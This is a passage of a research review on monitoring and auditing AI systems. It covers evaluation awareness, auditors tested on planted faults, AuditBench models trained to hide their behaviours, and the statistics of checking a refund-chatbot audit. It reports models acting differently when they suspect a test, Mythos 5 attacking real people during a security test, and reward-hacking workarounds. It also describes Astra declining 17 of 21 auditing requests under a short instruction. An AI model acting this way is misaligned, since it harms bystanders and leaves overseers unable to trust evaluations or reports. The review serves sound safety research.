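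*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AISI report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (December 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some of them faster than expected. In an earlier evaluation, UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

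In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found that telling agents they were in a test made no significant difference to how they performed in safety evaluations. Telling them what the evaluation was meant to measure changed their performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong.

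They also found that all six models did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use, and that the gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. So we can't assume that suspicion always makes a model look better than it is.

A small experiment with a newer model seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into taking a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. After peralice added a line calling the task "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7%. For the older Claude Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%.

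The added line tells the model that it is being tested and hints at what the test measures. Given Hsu and Arnesen's results, the hint could be responsible, in which case the two findings would agree. Rerunning the task with a line that mentions only a benchmark would help settle this. The experiment covers one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

Adding a line that tells a model it is being tested does not measure the effect of suspicion the model already had. Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the line, so the drop from 34% to 7% is only the effect of being told. The effect of its own suspicion could be larger or smaller.

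In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic uses activation-reading tools to look for suspicion that the model doesn't express. A judge gives each transcript a score of 6 or more out of 10 if the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. By this measure, such awareness influenced a choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how, and how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection seems right, because the score contains a causal claim, and Karvonen and colleagues' results give little reason to trust such a claim from activation readings alone.

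Comparing successive models doesn't isolate the cause of a change in behavior, because a new model can differ from the old one in several ways at once. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they were more aware of being evaluated.

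The disagreement follows an incident in July 2026, when Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the security test it was taking. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. That reasoning does not establish why the model acted as it did, or that it would have left real people alone.

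However, Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So a belief that nobody was real can't explain all the attacks, unless the model believed one thing while acting and another while answering. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

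## Testing the auditor on systems with planted faults

Besides testing what an explanation predicts, researchers can check an auditor by creating the fault themselves. They put a known defect into some working systems, leave others unchanged, and ask the auditor to examine them all without telling it which ones have the defect.

The clean systems matter as much as the faulty ones, because an auditor that flags everything would catch every planted defect. The test therefore has to count both misses and false alarms. The researchers also need to set the judging rules before they read any reports, since a generous judge can match a vague report to almost any defect.

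### Twenty-four flawed stroke models

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, ran a test of this kind on models trained with real patient data. The records came from the International Stroke Trial, a study of 19,435 patients in the 1990s. Each model uses 25 facts recorded when a patient entered the trial to predict either death within six months, or death or dependency at six months. Four kinds of model and two outcomes gave eight clean models. Liu and Yang made three flawed copies of each one, with a different kind of flaw in each copy:

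- *An under-predicted subgroup.* One model gave too low a risk for women who had lost half their field of vision.
- *A reversed risk factor.* In another, drowsiness on arrival lowered the predicted risk instead of raising it.
- *An implausible step.* In a third, the risk jumped as soon as systolic blood pressure passed 159.

The subgroup and step flaws changed the prediction by 1.0 on the log-odds scale, which these models use to add up risks. For a patient with a 20% risk, subtracting 1.0 lowers the prediction to about 8%.

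GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could invent patients, get the model's predictions for them and run calculations, but it couldn't see the model's internals or any real patient's outcome. Its instructions were to describe the model, list its problems, and list any relationships that a doctor wouldn't expect. They listed the three kinds of problem but didn't mention that anyone had planted one.

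Each flaw was a layer of code around a clean model. The tool's original error messages would have revealed that layer whenever a call failed, so Liu and Yang fixed them before the first run to keep the auditor blind. Afterwards, they checked the 1,219 tool calls from these runs and found no attempt to look inside the tool.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed risk factors. Astra either found the flaw in all three runs on a model or missed it in all three, so the effective sample size is 24 models, and the 95% interval is 80% to 99%. Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs.

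### The other thousand reports

Astra listed 1,132 problems. A program could check 1,089 of them against the model, and 655 of those (60%) failed the check. Liu and Yang had expected no more than 10% to fail.

The check looked at the model's average behaviour. To pass, a reported step or subgroup had to measure at least 0.25 in log-odds, enough to move a 20% risk to about 24%. Liu and Yang later sorted the failures by what was actually in the model:

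| Result of checking the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present on average, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Nearly all the reports in the second row describe steps in the predictions of two kinds of model that combine many simple cut-offs, such as whether a patient is over 71. These models' predictions always move in small steps, which Astra reported as problems. The median reported step was 0.15, which raises a 20% risk to 22.5%, and one in eight was below 0.05.

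These reports were accurate but mostly useless. The prompt had defined a problem as something a careful clinical reviewer would want corrected, and said the list could be empty. Astra measured the models well but was poor at judging which features mattered.

The 15% that the program couldn't find are harder to excuse, because they may be true only of one invented patient that Astra was looking at, or not true at all. Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models, and in 11 of them the program couldn't find the first problem listed.

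### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a hospital group has 100 models, 10 of which have flaws like the planted ones, and it treats any reported problem as an alarm. At the rates in this study, the alarm goes off for about 96% of the flawed models and for 21 in 24 (87.5%) of the clean ones. The share of alarms that are right is:

(0.96 × 10) / (0.96 × 10 + 0.875 × 90) = 9.6 / 88.4 = 11%

Each of the hospital group's models had a 10% chance of being flawed before the audit, so the group has learned almost nothing from the alarm. In the study, the same alarm was right about 77% of the time, but only because three-quarters of the models were flawed. A success rate measured on mostly faulty systems therefore doesn't apply where faults are rare.

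A stricter alarm works better. The hospital group could look only at the first problem on each list and have a program check it against the model, which requires no patient outcomes. The first problem was the planted flaw in 68 of 72 runs on flawed models, and it passed the check in 6 of 24 runs on clean models. The table compares the two alarms with a hypothetical auditor that finds as many flaws but has a false-positive rate of 5%.

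| Alarm | Flawed models flagged, of 10 | Clean models flagged, of 90 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any problem reported | 9.6 | 78.8 | 11% |
| First problem passes the check | 9.4 | 22.5 | 30% |
| Imaginary auditor, 5% false positives | 9.6 | 4.5 | 68% |

These figures are rough because the 24 clean runs cover only eight models. "Clean" also means only that nobody planted a flaw. A model trained on real patient data may have faults of its own, so some of the alarms counted as false may be correct.

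### Describing the model and describing patients

Astra described the models very accurately. For each model it wrote a simpler formula, which on average accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the model's predictions, compared with 95.9% for a standard formula of the kind an analyst would fit. Astra's formulas were long, though, with a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the standard formulas.

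An accurate description of a model includes whatever noise the model has learned. Astra listed 601 relationships in the clean models that weren't among the established risk factors, and Liu and Yang tested them on patients who joined the trial later. They counted a relationship as holding if it went in the stated direction and was statistically significant after adjusting for the other inputs. For comparison, they tested relationships from three other sources, including a regression scan, a program that picks the strongest associations in the training data.

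| Source of the relationships | Held in later patients | Held, among those that first passed on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 68 of 601 (11%) | 34 of 103 (33%) |
| Regression scan | 28 of 101 (28%) | 25 of 82 (30%) |
| Strongest interactions in the models | 35 of 348 (10%) | 18 of 79 (23%) |
| Random pairs | 20 of 348 (6%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |

The comparison in the first column is unfair to Astra, because the scan's shorter list contains only its strongest candidates. Once every relationship had to pass the same test on the training data, Astra and the scan did about equally well. Astra found 19 distinct relationships that passed both tests, and the scan had also found 16 of them. Astra's estimates only weakly predicted which relationships would hold, with an AUROC of 0.66.

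Even a relationship that holds in later patients is only an association. The pneumonia model's rule about asthma would probably have passed this test.

### Scripts, queries and weights

Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program to look for the flaws. It found all 24, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. The comparison favours the program, because they knew the three kinds of flaw, gave it a list of established risk factors and had it use the same measures as the check. Even so, an early version found none of the planted subgroups in a trial on simulated outcomes, and they had to revise it.

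Astra's prompt also named the three kinds of problem, so the study doesn't show how well Astra would find a kind of flaw it hadn't been told about. A language model would be more useful than a script for finding such flaws.

Earlier the same month, Liu and Yang (2026) asked in *Computation, not weight access* whether an auditor needs to see a model's weights, the numbers that determine what a neural network computes. They trained networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and planted a relationship in some of them. With the weights in the prompt and no tools, Astra found the relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. It became unreliable on networks of 3,457 weights, where it found one of the two kinds of relationship in only one of three runs.

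Astra found the relationship in all 39 runs when it had a calculator, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. It did just as well when the calculator gave it only the network's predictions and not the weights. An outside auditor could therefore do this kind of work without the vendor disclosing how its model is built.

In the same study, Astra raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted in them. Most of the difference between this result and the 21 alarms in 24 runs comes from how false alarms were counted. Here a false alarm meant describing a sizeable effect in one of two places where other networks had a planted relationship. Astra still listed three to eight "unexpected" relationships in each of these networks, which were small, real irregularities that the network had learned. 21 runs without an alarm are also compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to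 15%. At 15%, only about 42% of the hospital group's alarms would be right.

One network was trained on records that often omitted deaths among women farmers over 65. With the calculator, Astra identified this group in all six runs and correctly put the age limit at 65. A script found the group in under a second but put the limit at 70.

When Astra had no tools, the system instruction, the standing text that sets out how a model should behave, had a large effect. Under a one-sentence instruction, Astra declined 17 of 21 requests to find or repair a distorted subgroup, arguing, for example, that nobody can say a group's risk is too low without a reference to compare it with. Liu and Yang agree that its arguments were mathematically correct. Under a longer instruction, which said to choose the most defensible option, carry on and leave out disclaimers, it declined none of 24 requests. The longer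 instruction suited this task but would be risky in a causal audit, where the right answer is sometimes to abstain.

Clearing a healthy system seems harder than finding a fault. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks that decide whether a radiotherapy request needs a physicist's attention. Without tools, Claude named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. Of five healthy networks, it cleared only two without being forced to answer. It cleared a third tentatively when its time ran out and never reached a verdict on a fourth. It raised a false alarm on the fifth, and its attempted repair made 2,018 correct decisions wrong.

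A safety filter interrupted most of the audits of healthy networks, which may have made those audits harder. Running the networks on test requests and comparing the results with the written rules exposed every flaw in under a second. If someone can write down exactly what a system should do, that test should come before any audit by a language model.

### Language models with implanted behaviours

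Nobody can write down everything a chatbot should do, so researchers test auditors on language models with planted faults, meaning models trained to behave in some unwanted way.

In 2025, Anthropic tested three auditing agents on models with planted faults. The first had to discover the secret goal of a model trained to hide it. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When many agents worked in parallel and the system pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used this task to develop the agent, so the rate may be too high. The second agent wrote tests for a named behaviour, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious conversations for a person to review.

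*AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), is a larger test with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise, or writing code that passes only the known tests. The researchers implanted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with documents describing it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to its behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this second stage, the models trained on documents admitted to their behaviour in response to about half of the test prompts.

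The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The researchers then added one tool at a time and found what they call a "tool-to-agent gap": a tool could bring up good evidence of the behaviour without helping the agent to identify it. They give three reasons:

- *Agents neglect useful tools.* One tool made the target continue a piece of raw text, outside the chat format, where it might reveal more. Agents never used it in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When a second model wrote varied prompts for the tool and ran them all, success rose to 58.0%, the best result of any tool.
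- *Misleading output distracts them.* Another tool altered the target's activations to make it more honest. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, agents followed these false leads, and success fell to 22.3%.
- *They draw the wrong conclusion.* One target became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Agents read summaries that described exactly this, and diagnosed sycophancy.

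Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and stronger auditors may use the same tools better. The scoring is generous, because the agent makes up to ten guesses and succeeds if any is right. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour and wrong guesses are not penalised, so the 58.0% success rate does not measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a normal model.

### The auditor's context changes the result

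An auditor of a language model usually has to provoke a behaviour before reporting it, so the result depends on the situations it creates. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, measured how much the result changes with the material the auditor receives. They used Petri, a program in which an auditor model creates a scenario and simulates everything in it except the target. A panel of judge models then scores the target's behaviour from 1 to 10.

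The clearest effects were on reward hacking, which in this study meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. When the auditor could look through a real codebase for inspiration, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing of auditor and target and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairings scored close to the minimum with or without the codebase. When the auditor could instead read transcripts of the target taking a related test, scores rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

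The transcripts came with a summary of the research paper behind the test, and the summary alone produced most of the increase. The auditor had therefore probably learned what kind of scenario to write, rather than the target's weaknesses. With differently worded instructions for the same behaviour, the transcripts had no effect on these scores, while a set of codebases still lowered them for three of the four pairings. Neither resource had a consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful requests.

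Slater and colleagues don't know why the codebase lowers the scores. It may limit the auditor to less provocative scenarios, in which case the scores with the codebase are too low. Or the target may cheat less when a task looks real, in which case the scores without it are too high. Either way, a score such as "4.8 for reward hacking" describes the target only in the situations that one auditor wrote with particular materials. Comparisons between two targets, or two versions of one, should therefore use the same auditor, instructions and materials.

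### Whether success carries over to natural faults

Nusrat and Nusrat's first four networks had a planted flaw, and Claude Opus 5.5 found it in all four. The networks also had an unintended flaw. They approved about a quarter of the requests whose only problem was a missing anatomical structure, and the model never reported this. The model may have stopped searching once it found one conspicuous fault, much as agents tend to repair one of two independent causes and stop.

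Anthropic's agents found behaviour in Claude 4 models that nobody had planted, including a tendency for conversations to drift into a "spiritual bliss" state. This shows that such an auditor can find unplanted faults, but nobody knows how many it missed.

Planted faults can be easier to find than natural ones because of how researchers create them. In AuditBench, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, but the easiest group had learned them from documents, while the hardest had learned them from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. An error injected into an agent transcript can also leave a trace that even a word-counting program detects.

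Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied this more carefully in *The Model Organism Lottery*. A "model organism" is a model with an implanted behaviour. They used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. An activation oracle then identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. When they worked the quirk into the model's normal training data, which is closer to how a natural one would arise, the oracle's average success rate was 10.8%.

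These models had about a billion parameters, and the result concerns tools that read activations, so it may not apply to an auditor that only chats with its target. But it is consistent with Karvonen and colleagues' test, where such tools also failed to help predict the causes of natural behaviour.

Implanting a behaviour can also damage the rest of the model, and the damage doesn't always make an audit easier. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe a model that, after being trained to give one-word decisions, offered no reasons even when asked to explain itself. They also had an agent audit 163 models with an implanted medical bias. The agent found racial biases most often and age biases least often. Models with a racial bias revealed more about it if they had kept more of their medical knowledge, while models with a gender bias revealed less about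 it if they had kept more of their conversational ability. So no simple correction turns a score on damaged models into a score on normal ones.

A better check is to test the same method on natural behaviours already found by other means. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) did this for a method that briefly trains the target on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while changing only a small part of its weights. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up sooner. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on.

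The method also worked on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that trigger this, but none that made the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. When only 5% of the trainable weights could change, the model made false claims about running code at 64% of the level reached with full training, and showed the other two behaviours at 0% of that level. An auditor has to suspect a behaviour before it can use this method, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

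Planted faults are more informative when they vary. Liu and Yang's planted faults were mostly large, and the one Astra missed was the smallest reversal, so a range of sizes would show where detection begins to fail. At least one fault should be of a kind the prompt doesn't mention, and some systems should have two faults to test whether the auditor stops after finding the first.

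## Deciding whether to accept a model-written causal audit

An auditor that found most of the planted faults in a test can still be wrong about the system it is auditing now, so whoever commissioned the audit has to decide whether to accept each finding. The procedure below starts with the steps that take the least work, because many findings will fail before a rerun is needed.

| Step | What it guards against | What it costs |
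|---|---|---|
| 1. Rewrite the finding as "changing X changes Y by this much in these conditions" | Claims too vague to be wrong | Minutes |
| 2. Label the evidence as reading, adjusted data or intervention | Taking an association for the effect of a change | Minutes |
| 3. List rival causes and what each one predicts | Stopping at the first plausible story | Up to an hour with someone who knows the system |
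| 4. Fix the measure, the threshold and the number of runs | Redefining success after seeing the results | Minutes |
| 5. Have a separate program rerun the decisive contrast | Mistakes and luck in the auditor's own runs | A few hundred runs |
| 6. Include the unedited version and an irrelevant edit in the same batch | A baseline that was high by luck, or an effect of editing anything at all | Half as many runs again |
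| 7. Repeat the test on fresh cases | A result that holds for one prompt only | Several hundred more runs |
| 8. Compare the finding with a record of all attempts | A chance result picked from many | Almost nothing, if software keeps the record from the start |
| 9. Accept, downgrade or reject | Weak claims that survive as vague warnings | Someone has to sign the decision |

*Reading* covers anything the auditor concludes from transcripts, the target's activations or the target's account of itself. *Adjusted data* are records of runs that nobody assigned at random. *Intervention* means that someone changed X and ran the target again. To *downgrade* a finding is to replace it with a weaker one that the evidence supports, such as an association instead of an effect.

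### Three findings about a refund chatbot

Suppose a travel company's chatbot sometimes promises refunds that the company's rules forbid. A language model audits it and reports three findings:

- The instruction "always put the customer first" makes the chatbot promise forbidden refunds.
- The model update in March made the problem worse.
- The chatbot promises refunds because it wants to avoid conflict.

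The auditor based its finding about the instruction on one conversation about a cancelled tour. It sampled 30 answers with the instruction in place, and 18 promised a forbidden refund. It then deleted the instruction and sampled 30 more, of which 13 promised one. It also tried fourteen other edits but left them out of its report.

The rewritten finding is that deleting the instruction lowers the share of answers with a forbidden promise from 60% to 43%, in this conversation and with the current model. This is already less impressive than the original wording, "makes the chatbot promise", which suggests that the promises would stop without the instruction. By the auditor's own figures, 43% of answers would still contain one.

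Having the auditor write findings this way from the start is easier. Liu and Yang had GPT-6 Astra end each audit of a stroke model with a block of structured data that gave the input or group of patients for each problem and, for steps and subgroups, the size of the effect. All 102 audits came back in a valid form, so a program could check them without anyone interpreting the prose.

The finding about the instruction is based on an intervention. The one about the March update is based on recorded data, because nobody can run the old version of the model anymore. The one about conflict is an interpretation of transcripts, and it can't be rewritten as it stands because it doesn't identify a particular X that changes. The reviewer therefore rejects it as a finding but may keep it as a hypothesis. One way to test it is to rewrite an angry customer's message in a calm tone, which should reduce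 the promises if the chatbot does avoid conflict.

Several things other than the instruction could explain the difference. It may be due to chance. Deleting any sentence might help, because a shorter prompt makes the refund rules stand out, in which case deleting an unrelated sentence should work as well. The grading model may count "I'll ask about a refund" as a promise, which a person would notice after reading twenty answers. Another instruction may also be enough to produce the promises on its own, which would make this one look less important than it is.

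The company then settles on the yes-or-no question the grader will answer and decides that a drop of at least 20 points would justify rewriting its instructions.

### Whether 13 in 30 is fewer than 18 in 30

The difference between the two versions is 5 answers in 30, or 16.7 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance, is:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 30 + 0.43 × 0.57 / 30) = 0.127, or 12.7 points

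The approximate 95% interval is 16.7 ± 1.96 × 12.7, or from an 8-point rise to a 42-point fall. The auditor therefore hasn't established that deleting the instruction helps, but it hasn't ruled out a very large benefit either.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting standard errors like this one with every test score of a language model. The method relies on the central limit theorem, which applies to large samples, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the resulting intervals are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points. The choice of method hardly matters here. Combining Wilson intervals for each version, which work better with small counts, gives a range from an 8-point rise to a 39-point fall.

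The choice of confidence interval matters a lot when a behaviour disappears. If the edit had left 0 promises in 30 answers, the usual formula would give the new rate an interval of zero width, as if the chatbot could never make such a promise again. A Wilson interval would allow for a true rate of up to 11%.

The auditor's sample was too small from the start. To detect a fall from 60% to 40% with 80% power, meaning that the test finds a fall of this size four times in five, each version needs about:

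n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.2² ≈ 95 answers

With 30 answers per version, the test would detect such a fall only about 35% of the time.

The fourteen unreported edits are also a problem because testing more edits raises the chance of a false finding. If none of the fifteen edits has an effect and the auditor runs an independent test of each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. The risk is somewhat lower if the auditor compares every edit with the same 30 original answers, because those comparisons aren't independent. With the Bonferroni correction for fifteen tests, each edit needs a p-value of 0.0033 or lower, which brings the overall chance back to about 5% whether or not the comparisons are independent.

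Deleting the instruction gave a p-value of about 0.2, which isn't significant even without the correction. To be significant with the correction, the deletion would have had to cut the promises from 18 to 6 or fewer.

A correction this strict also hides real effects. One way to avoid this is to replay the auditor on resampled data, as described earlier. A simpler way is to use the fifteen edits only to choose a candidate, then test that candidate once on new answers, which needs no correction.

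### Running the contrast again

The reviewer has a short program sample 100 new answers to each of three versions of the prompt:

| Version | Answers with a forbidden promise |
|---|---|
| Original | 50 of 100 |
| "Always put the customer first" deleted | 30 of 100 |
| A sentence about opening hours deleted | 47 of 100 |

Sampling the original again is useful even though the auditor already has 30 answers to it. The auditor chose this behaviour because it was common in those answers, and a batch picked for its high count tends to overstate the true rate. CHIVE has the same weakness, because it measures each edit against the batch in which the screening model noticed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues required a change of at least 50 points for a true claim, so the overstatement probably did little harm there, but it could account for a good part of a 17-point fall.

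Deleting the instruction lowers the promises by 20 points, with an interval from 7 to 33, while deleting the opening hours lowers them by only 3. The reviewer should compare the two edits directly, because a statistically significant effect and a nonsignificant one can be close in size. The difference here is 17 points, with an interval from 4 to 30, so the instruction's length alone doesn't explain its effect.

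Researchers who edit images use a similar control. Editing software can leave subtle traces all over a picture, so *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes images that went through the software without any intended change.

The reviewer should also leave the target's settings unchanged. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, makes the answers vary less, but Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour under study. In the extreme case of a chatbot that answers with a single word, a 60% tendency to say "yes" becomes "always" at temperature zero and a 43% tendency becomes "never", so an effect of 17 percentage points would look like one of 100.

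Reruns catch errors even when the original result looked clear. Karvonen and colleagues had already discarded borderline changes, but when a second agent reran the edits behind 1,637 of CHIVE's claims about Gemma, about one in eight results did not recur.

### From one conversation to many

The rerun supports a claim about one conversation, but the company wants to know about refund requests in general. The effect will differ between conversations, and more answers to the same one can't show by how much. Adapted to this case, Miller's formula for the standard error of the average effect is:

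SE = √((ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / n)

Here n is the number of conversations and K is the number of answers to each version of each conversation. ω² is how much the true effect varies between conversations, and σ₁² and σ₂² are how much the answers to each version vary by chance within a conversation. Suppose the effect has a standard deviation of 20 points between conversations, so that ω² = 0.04, and σ₁² and σ₂² are both 0.2. The company could spend 600 answers in several ways:

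| Conversations | Answers per version of each | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 14 points |
| 60 | 5 | 9 points |
| 300 | 1 | 7.5 points |

Spreading the answers over more conversations is better, but if the conversations are related, the true margin of error will be larger than calculated. Miller gives an example from DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large.

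Suppose the reviewer takes 60 conversations that the auditor never saw, collects five answers per version, and finds an average fall of 10 points, with an interval from 1 to 19. The instruction has a real effect, but it is smaller than the 20 points the company was looking for.

The reviewer accepts the finding for the cancelled tour and weakens the general claim to "deleting the instruction lowers forbidden promises by about 10 points on average". Deleting one sentence is easy, so the company may do it anyway. But it can't treat the problem as explained and should keep looking for what produces the remaining promises.

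The reviewer can trust this result more if the auditor kept a full record. Liu and Yang set a good example by listing seven changes they made to their plan before the first run and two analyses they computed late, and by marking every analysis they thought of after seeing the results. However, they kept the plan in a private repository, so outsiders can't verify the dates.

### When nobody can run the experiment

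The finding about the March update has to be handled differently because the old version no longer exists. In the log, forbidden promises appear in 10% of refund conversations before the update and 15% after it.

Medical researchers often face this situation. Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, present TARGET, a 21-item checklist from 2025. It covers studies that use existing records to imitate a randomised trial that nobody ran. The researchers describe the trial they would have liked to run, and beside each part of it they explain what the records offer instead. For the chatbot, part of that comparison might look like this:

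| | The trial | The log |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | All refund conversations in one month | Refund conversations in February and April |
| Treatment | Old or new version, by coin flip | Old version in February, new version in April |
| Start | The customer's first message | The customer's first message |
| Outcome | A forbidden promise | The same, with one grader for both months |
| Assumption | The coin was fair | Customers in the two months were alike, after adjustment |

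The decision to accept the audit now depends on the assumption in the last row. Laying out the comparison like this takes about an hour and stops an auditor from hiding that assumption in a phrase such as "after controlling for relevant factors".

The start row prevents a common error. Suppose an auditor reports that agent runs that call a "save progress" tool rarely crash. A run that crashes at step 3 had little chance to call the tool, so the runs with a save are partly a selection of runs that had already survived for a while. They would look safer even if saving did nothing. Epidemiologists call the guaranteed survival before the save "immortal time". To avoid this error, the auditor could take all runs still going at step 10, group them by whether the agent had saved by then, and count only the crashes after that.

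Cashin and colleagues suggest two kinds of extra analysis that suit the chatbot. One is a *negative control*, such as an outcome that the treatment can't have affected. Customers write their opening message before the chatbot answers, so the update can't have changed the share of those messages that threaten a bad review. If that share doubled between February and April, the customers had changed. If it stayed the same, that is some evidence that the customers were similar, but only in ways that would show up in an opening message.

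The other is a *quantitative bias analysis*, which works out how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to produce the result. Suppose the chatbot makes forbidden promises in 30% of conversations about cancelled trips and 5% of other refund conversations, whichever version is running, and the log doesn't record cancellations. To explain the whole increase in the overall rate from 10% to 15%, the share of conversations about cancelled trips would have to double from 20% to 40%. The company can check the actual share in its booking records. If it rose only from 20% to 24%, cancellations would explain just one of the five percentage points.

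Until someone does this, the finding is recorded as "forbidden promises were more common after the March update", without "because of". A completed TARGET checklist wouldn't change that. Cashin and colleagues stress that the checklist is for reporting a study, not for judging whether it is biased, so an auditor could fill in every item honestly and still get the wrong answer.

### Whether reviewers catch causal errors

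It would be cheaper to have someone read the report and skip the reruns. The evidence that this works is weak.

The judge model in CHIVE checks that the yes-or-no question captures the behaviour fairly, that the descriptions of the edits match what changed, and that the experiments isolate the claimed cause. Claude Opus 4.6 was both investigator and judge in the main runs, so the two roles may share blind spots. The explanation of the randomNum mistake passed this review even though it dismissed a cause that the experiments had not ruled out.

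CHIVE's filter for edits that changed several things at once shows that a second model can find confounded experiments, but it doesn't show how many the model missed. A reviewing model can also introduce errors. In the tests by Chang and Geng described earlier, critique led models to abandon almost a third of their correct answers to causal questions.

People catch some errors that automated checks miss. In the work on edited images, people checked 141 examples by hand and found the edit and its description correct in 87.9%, leaving about 17 with a fault. But a bad edit is easier to notice than a missing confounder, and experts often disagree about causes, as the three who marked agent failures for In and colleagues did.

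In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes judging explanations by whether they help an expert notice when a model is wrong. An explanation that makes people trust a wrong answer would fail, even if they find it clear. This seems a better standard than asking readers whether they are satisfied, but the paper is a research agenda and reports no results.

A reviewer with private data can at least reach a different conclusion from the developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agrees that the catastrophic risks were low, but thinks it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. This one disagreement doesn't show how often reviewers are right.

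Anyone who relies on a reviewer can measure how reliable the reviewer is by planting errors in reports, as researchers plant faults in systems. They could take twenty sound reports, spoil ten by removing a control or describing an association as an effect, and count both the errors the reviewer catches and the sound reports the reviewer rejects. Ten errors give only a rough estimate, since a reviewer who catches eight could have a true detection rate anywhere from 49% to 94%.

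Where a program can rerun the contrast, it makes sense to spend money on that first. People are more useful for what a program can't do, such as questioning whether the company chose the right measure or asking refunds staff about causes that aren't on the list.

### Getting access for the rerun

A reviewer needs access to the target to rerun a contrast. For prediction models, Liu and Yang found that being able to send inputs and receive predictions was enough access. They also note that hospitals and regulators increasingly receive models without their training data, which rules out checks that depend on that data.

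To rerun the refund chatbot, a reviewer needs the full text of its instructions, the exact version of the model and its settings. For an agent, the reviewer also needs its tools, a saved copy of its environment and a check that restored runs match the originals. It is best to write all this into the contract, because a supplier has little reason to agree to it after a bad report.

Checking an audit of an unreleased model depends on what access the developer allows. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which publishes its own results. Anthropic says it is granting this access because it can't make all the relevant information public, since some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users.

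According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that outsiders saw the evidence and roughly what is missing, but they can't repeat the check. A finding like that should have its own label, such as "confirmed by METR, evidence not public".

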